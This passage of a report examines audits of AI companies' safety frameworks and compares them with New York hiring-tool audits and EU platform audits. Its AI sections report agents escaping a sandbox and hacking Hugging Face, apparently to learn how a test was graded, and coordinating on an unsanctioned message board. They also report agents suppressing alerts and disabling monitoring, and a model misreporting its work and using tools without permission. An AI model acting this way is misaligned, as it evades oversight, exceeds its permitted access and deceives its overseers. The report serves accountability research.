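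The new policy relies more on publishing risk reports, which Anthropic aims to have outside parties review. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some say in how Anthropic is governed, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. An auditor could not have counted the lack of a request as a breach.

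### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but applied the rating as a precaution.

The dispute was about what the rating required. Under the framework, models with high cybersecurity risk need special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If the group was right, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which had been in force for about a month.

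OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

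That timing makes the reply hard to assess. Unless OpenAI has an internal document from before the tests with the same interpretation, it settled the meaning of its promise on the day it released a model that the promise might have covered, and "cannot be determined" would be a fairer verdict than a pass.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

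Several outside experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). A model reaches this level if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard.

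Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had reached the threshold, but he pointed out a possible defence. The first route requires unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

OpenAI's threshold applies to a model acting independently, but about 700 agents took part in the attack. If one agent could not have carried it out alone, OpenAI could argue that neither model had reached the threshold, even though the harm to Hugging Face would be the same.

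When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI didn't answer directly but promised a technical report after a review with external advisers and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High.

The attack also reopened the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. Even under OpenAI's interpretation, a model with high cyber risk and long-range autonomy needs the extra safeguards, and these models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnson asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could perhaps say that it learned how autonomous the models were only from the attack, but a company that makes a safeguard depend on autonomy needs to test for autonomy before it omits the safeguard.

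### Two models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making Astra the first model it planned to release at that level, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had also deactivated the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

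OpenAI says that after the attack it stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It waited longer to resume some larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

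The pause was real and presumably expensive, but it isn't clear that it met the promise to "halt further development", because OpenAI stopped some training and continued other work. The framework allows development to resume once the company has specified standards for Critical models, so the answer also depends on when OpenAI finished writing them. An auditor could settle most of this with a list of the work that continued, the date on which OpenAI first had good reason to think a model was Critical, and the date on which it adopted the standards.

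The promise is also weaker than it first seems, because the passage that Nolan quotes requires OpenAI only to have "specified" safeguards before development can continue. The company could arguably end a halt by describing the safeguards in a document. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, took the promise to mean that OpenAI must implement them first.

In late September OpenAI went further and scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Jain said the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead more often without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when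 that might be unsafe.

OpenAI confirmed that its newest model, which it shelved, "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The bar was a standard of behaviour. Nobody suggested that the model had gained a dangerous ability, so the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework might not have stopped the release. Jain did not give a score that the model had failed to reach, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell or whether the next model will be held to the same standard.

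The decision to cancel the launch still counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up revenue and its staff had found the problem before any customer did. But OpenAI was under pressure, since California was already investigating the Hugging Face attack. The decision would be stronger evidence of how the company usually behaves if it had been made without that pressure.

### What a compliance review would report

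A compliance reviewer would sort these cases quite differently from someone who wanted to know whether the companies had become more or less careful.

| Case | What happened | Who judged it publicly | Likely result of a compliance review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 evaluations | Anthropic missed three requirements | Anthropic | Breach |
| Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 | Anthropic changed it before the release | A journalist | No breach |
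| Anthropic's commitments to pause | Anthropic dropped them | Anthropic announced the new policy | No breach |
| Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The parties dispute what the promise meant | The Midas Project and OpenAI | Cannot be determined without earlier documents |
| Models in the Hugging Face attack | Experts suspect that they were Critical | Outside experts | Depends on test records and the meaning of "all severity levels" |
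| Astra | OpenAI applied the Critical threshold and paused some work | OpenAI | Depends on when it specified its standards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI | No known published threshold to test |

A compliance reviewer compares each of a company's decisions with the text in force on that day. The reviewer reports a breach if the company breaks its threshold, but not if it first changes the threshold to allow the decision. A company that changed its threshold a day before the decision therefore gets the same clean result as one that left its threshold unchanged and kept to it.

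Even an auditor who read every message at Anthropic in 2025 could not have reported the removal of its ASL-4 promise as a breach, unless the policy restricted such changes.

With little extra work, reviewers could check a company's decision on each major release against both the framework in force when it began training the model and the one in force at release. They would list separately any decision that satisfies only the later version, along with the company's explanation. Being listed wouldn't mean that a company had breached its framework, and some of the changes would be improvements, but readers could see which promises the company had removed before they could apply.

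Without such a list, a falling number of breaches could mean either better behaviour or looser frameworks.

### What METR found with access to Anthropic's evidence

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe enough, asking each time whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible". METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with the assessment.

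Access to both the redacted and unredacted versions matters because a company can redact whatever weakens its case. A reviewer who has read the full report can tell the public whether the redactions are misleading without revealing what was removed. Anthropic again shared the unredacted text with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR commented on the redactions. METR found that Anthropic's report generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted further analysis in some places.

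METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

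A small survey can easily miss a minority view. If 15 people answered and none thought that a model could replace a colleague, up to about 18 percent of all staff could still think so, even if the 15 were a random sample. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small error that a reader of the published summary could not have discovered.

A larger gap in the argument was that Anthropic had focused on whether the model could fully automate research. A model that greatly speeds up research could be dangerous long before it can fully automate it.

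METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own later tests of the model supported this and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. An auditor who only had to say whether the conclusion was right would have passed the report without telling readers that the company's argument was poor, and the company might next make a poor argument about a more dangerous model.

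METR published both its review of the original text and an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. Readers can therefore compare the two, and Anthropic can't quietly fix the text and leave the impression that it was always sound.

METR was still mostly checking a case written by Anthropic, using material Anthropic had provided. A reviewer in that position can find a miscounted answer in a survey, but is much less likely to learn about a survey or test that the company never mentioned.

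### From one company to four

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally, including the risk that agents would start running outside the companies' control. METR says the report explicitly notes any redactions by the companies that were important to its conclusions.

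The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, using newer models, so even an accurate assessment of a company in March was an unreliable guide to it by then. Taking part in the pilot also did not commit a company to being audited, and other developers did not take part.

In August, OpenAI and two independent firms published reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

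METR and Hugging Face differ on why the agents broke in. Hugging Face said the intrusion seemed to be an attempt to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. This matters for prevention because a company could lock away the answer key and still have agents break into other systems to find out what the graders want.

Outsiders could hardly have counted the agents or inferred their motives without OpenAI's records. But motives inferred from what the agents wrote are only as reliable as the agents' accounts of themselves. An investigation of one attack also can't show how often OpenAI's other tests went wrong, and that soon became the main factual question in California's lawsuit.

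### How companies responded to outside findings

The Belfer Center's November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outside evaluations of their models. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most capable models.

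They then narrowed the findings down:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

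So 86 percent of the significant findings had no such response. The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what may be a credible hazard, so a company can't easily dismiss the findings as concerns it never shared.

The 86 percent can include warnings that companies acted on. A mitigation counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or whose staff had already found it, would count as not responding. The researchers had only public evidence, so they could not see private fixes or confidential discussions with evaluators.

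Some of the 154 were therefore probably fixed, but no outsider can say how many. This is a problem for auditors, because a company that doesn't record which finding led to which change can't easily show that it takes findings seriously. The researchers call for formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on those in industries such as drugs, transport and finance. A framework could include a simple version of this, such as a promise to reply to every significant finding in writing within 60 days. A compliance reviewer could test that promise by comparing the list of findings with the list of replies.

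Governments, like the companies, mostly did not respond. The study found a documented policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. His central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

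According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, anyone relying on the company's public reports, including most of those trying to judge whether it followed its framework, did not know about roughly two-thirds of the incidents.

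California could compel OpenAI to provide evidence that evaluators can only request. The California Department of Justice served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state needed such powers partly because SB 53 hadn't required OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

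Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications. In early October, Boone writes, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research in which more capable models were harder to supervise. Using these publications against OpenAI gives companies a reason to conceal their failures, because a company that publishes them gives a prosecutor material that a more secretive competitor keeps to itself. The alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 is a good reason not to excuse OpenAI, but it would help if the law punished concealment more heavily than the failures a company reports.

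OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, and to its stronger safeguards. His reply is partly persuasive, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said about itself.

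The suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The nuisance claim doesn't require Bonta to prove that any model had reached the Critical threshold, so he can avoid the argument over "all severity levels".

The civil penalties may be modest. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, though other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices and end the alleged nuisance. To write such an order, a judge would have to decide what safeguards OpenAI needs when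 it tests dangerous models, which the company has so far decided for itself.

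## What happened where audits were required without a pass mark

Some employers and online platforms faced audits without a pass mark before AI developers did. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias, but it has set no limit on how much bias is acceptable. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. These audits cover how the platforms assess and reduce risks to society, but there are few rules on how much risk may remain. Neither set of audits deals with catastrophic risks from AI models, but the published reports show what auditors do without a pass mark.

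### New York's impact ratio

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment about whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

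The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the tool advances 80 of the men (40 percent) and 42 of the women (28 percent). The women's impact ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

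US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example must publish its ratio of 0.7 but can then keep using the tool, and the same would be true at 0.2, though other discrimination laws still apply.

Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at 0.33 times the rate of men. The city's formula doesn't require the auditor to calculate that second ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*,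 also object that the required figures often don't represent how employers use the tools.

The law was based on the theory that publicity could replace a limit on bias. Applicants could avoid employers that used biased tools, and employers would then press software vendors for fairer tools.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

This works only if applicants can find the audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers in October and November 2023 and search for audits from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ in other kinds of work.

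The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some presumably didn't use such tools, and others had decided that their tools didn't "substantially assist" their decisions. Two employers can use the same product and reach opposite conclusions, because the answer depends on how much weight each gives to the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to.

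Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding the audit may have been legally prudent, since a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence against the company. The researchers calculated that ignoring the city's law would cost at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

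Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the rate of 9 low ratios in 386 less than it seems to, because each audit reports many ratios. If every ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 38 percent chance of containing at least one low ratio.

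Missing data makes even an accurately calculated ratio hard to interpret. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above another 50 women applied without giving their sex. If the tool rejected all 50, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 200, and their impact ratio about 0.53. If it advanced all 50, the rate would be 92 out of 200 and the ratio 1.15.

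These are extreme cases, but Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits that disclosed enough data and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

### What auditors could choose

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most of the auditors liked the aim of the law but didn't think it worked well. Their most practical problem was access to data, because the employer hires the auditor but a software vendor often holds the data, and the law places no duty on the vendor. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

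The city's rules also said little about which data to use. One auditor pointed out that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. When an employer had too little historical data, the auditor could use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't reveal anything about how the tool treats real people.

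Auditors also disagreed about their role. Some advised clients on reducing bias as well as auditing them, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. According to the interviews, some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and considered that independent.

A pass mark would not have solved these problems and might have made some of them worse. If employers needed a ratio of 0.8 and their auditors could choose the data, many audits would probably report a ratio just above 0.8. One auditing firm already stated whether tools had "passed" its own standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

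### Thirty-two audits checked by the city

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints from the public, but 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

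The department had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The lack of a limit explains why an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and change nothing. It can't explain why the department missed so many compliance problems, because those concerned requirements already in the law. It also doesn't explain why so few employers published anything, which probably has more to do with their freedom to decide whether the law covers them.

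Adding a minimum ratio alone could even have reduced the number of published audits, since an employer with a low ratio would have had one more reason to decide that its tool was exempt. Wright and colleagues think a better law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, but they consider it most important to remove most of the employer's discretion by covering any tool that gives applicants a simple score or ranking.

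The law had some effect even without a pass mark. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for decisions made by people instead.

### How Europe audits large platforms

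The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to far fewer, much larger companies. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU need an independent audit every year. Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024.

The auditors check dozens of duties, some as narrow as confirming to users that their reports of illegal content were received. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader. They require a platform to assess the "systemic risks" it creates, for example to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These duties are the most like an AI company's safety framework, because the platform identifies the risks and decides what to do about them.

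For each duty, the auditor can give one of three opinions:

- "positive" means that the platform complied;
- "positive with comments" means that it complied, but that the auditor has remarks on the benchmarks the platform supplied, or suggests improvements that don't affect the conclusion;
- "negative" means that it did not comply.

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The middle category matters most here because it allows an auditor to say that a platform's benchmark is too lax and still conclude that the platform complied.

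The European Commission set out the audit method in a delegated regulation, which fills in the details of the act. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists three risks from the draft that the auditor must plan around: inherent risk (that the platform breaks the rule), control risk (that the platform's own controls don't catch the breach) and detection risk (that the auditor doesn't catch it either). If the auditor still has reasonable doubts, they must run further tests, including tests of algorithms. For Articles 34 and 35, the auditor must analyse whether the platform assessed its risks diligently and whether its measures are effective. The regulation doesn't specify how much risk may remain, but it states that the auditor should define the audit criteria using information from the platform, including the platform's own benchmarks.

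### When the platform defines the words

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY audited Facebook against the text of the law and, where Meta had defined an unclear term, "management's definition" of it. EY's agreement with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta defined this as at least seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block, so it did not have to act against someone who posted illegal content six times. If a court decided that "frequently" meant three times, Meta would have been breaking the law, but an auditor using Meta's definition would have had no way to notice.

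EY's criterion came from outside the company it was auditing, unlike a threshold that an AI company sets for itself, but it was vague, and EY let the company define it. Holznagel argues that auditors have to interpret the law themselves, because otherwise they only check whether the platform follows its own reading of the law. He accepts that auditors would then sometimes disagree, as lower courts do.

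According to KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, 17 of the first 19 audits followed ISAE 3000, under which vague criteria are unsuitable. Accountants therefore have a reason to borrow the client's definition of "frequently", because it gives them a precise criterion without requiring them to interpret the law.

The DSA requires a platform's terms and conditions to be in clear and plain language. FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), checked this with specific readability tests and disclosed the benchmark. This suggests that auditors can sometimes make a vague requirement testable without help from the legislature or the company.

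This is harder to do for risk. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had linked each risk it identified to a measure against it. For example, platforms must carry out a new risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risk. In at least three audits, by three different firms, the auditor recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this but didn't suggest that any particular launch should have had an assessment, since that would have meant deciding what counts as critical.

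CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* found some evidence that auditors looked at how accurately platforms detected illegal content. These measurements might have helped them judge systemic risk, but auditors appear to have used them mainly to check other duties.

The audits did at least make the platforms' definitions public, so regulators and campaigners can now argue about whether seven infringements is too many, which they couldn't easily do before.

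### Where auditors gave no opinion

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of the provisions that applied to Facebook, including the main ones on systemic risk. EY's reason was that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. Auditors declined to give opinions on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

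Holznagel finds no basis for this in the act and points out that EY said Meta had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. Whatever the reason, readers learn least about the duties that a regulator already suspects a platform of breaking.

The Commission was also investigating X, but FTI gave opinions anyway. It was the only auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. Among other things, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the industry group and reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Since platforms choose and pay their auditors, other audit firms may have concluded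 that a negative opinion could lose them a client.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that the audit firms also disagreed about how investigations should affect the overall opinion. In the second round, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the number of investigations. X received a negative overall opinion for the same reason, even though it received no negative opinion on any single duty.

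Auditors did fail platforms in other areas. Of the 23 services in the second round, 19 received a negative overall opinion, though failing a few duties can be enough for that. The results for individual duties say more:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what was decided about content they reported, and how to challenge it (Article 16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
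| Keep the records behind the risk assessment (Article 34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (Article 35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

On the two broad duties about risk, auditors were more likely to comment than to give a clear pass, and they seldom failed a platform. We would expect this if they lacked a benchmark. By contrast, an auditor can check whether a notice tells the user how to challenge a decision, and can fail a platform for leaving this out without defending a judgment about risk. But the figures don't prove that benchmarks caused the difference, because platforms may be worse at sending notices than at assessing risks.

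There are few Commission decisions to compare with the auditors' opinions. By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations and concluded three, according to KPMG. Two ended in binding commitments and one in a €120 million fine for X over transparency duties. Neither KPMG nor Albert identifies a case in which the Commission contradicted an audit opinion. This is only weak evidence that the auditors were right, because they often gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating. FTI did give an opinion on X's systemic risks, but the Commission had not yet reached a decision on those when Albert wrote in December 2025.

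### What a benchmark would not have fixed

Better benchmarks would probably have helped auditors interpret the terms "frequently" and "critical impact", but would not have stopped them from skipping duties that were under investigation, or stopped X from replacing an auditor it disagreed with.

Auditors' inexperience also played a part. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, which compares how auditors checked the rules on influencer marketing, notes that most of the firms knew more about financial and sustainability reporting than about online platforms. Auditors had trouble even with factual claims, which hardly depend on what level of risk is acceptable. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the reports on nineteen platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency data.

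FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can give a negative opinion under a vague law. However, FTI's criticisms were largely about procedure, for example that X had not done assessments properly or could not produce them. FTI didn't have to decide how much risk to public debate would have been acceptable if X had followed the procedures properly.

### Whether early audits lead to standards

One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared Local Law 144 to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. On this view, waiting for good standards before requiring audits is a mistake, because nobody knows what a good standard looks like until people have tried auditing.

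New York provides some evidence for this. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derives detailed audit criteria from the law's requirements. One firm interviewed was working with another firm's draft criteria and ISAE 3000. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) drew on their firm's work under the law to advise other cities and states on data and metrics. Some auditors also said the law had led clients to keep better records of their AI systems and to talk about them more.

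Many of these people sell audits or related services, so they have an interest in seeing progress. Most of what they produced is also about how to do an audit, with much less about what result an employer should have to achieve. Auditors seem to have learned from practice which data they need, but they could hardly have learned how much discrimination the public should accept that way.

In Europe, the share of positive audit opinions on individual duties rose from 72 percent in the first round to 79 percent in the second, and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. Platforms may well have improved in response to the first audits, and KPMG found that their systems for assessing risk had matured. But X's negative opinions disappeared after it changed auditors, so better results don't always mean that a platform has improved its conduct.

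The clearest new benchmark came from regulators, who issued guidelines in July 2025 on how platforms should protect children. KPMG expects these to become the main benchmark for that duty. The first audits may have contributed to the guidelines, since *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Commission and national regulators searched the audits and the platforms' risk assessments for the most common risks. But neither KPMG nor Scott shows that they resulted from the audits.

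In the second round, auditors still had no consistent way of testing compliance with the duty to protect children. Some checked the platform's controls, some tested the results directly, and some did both. The guidelines should start to affect audits in the 2025/26 round, which will be the first real chance to see whether a common benchmark leads different auditors to similar conclusions.
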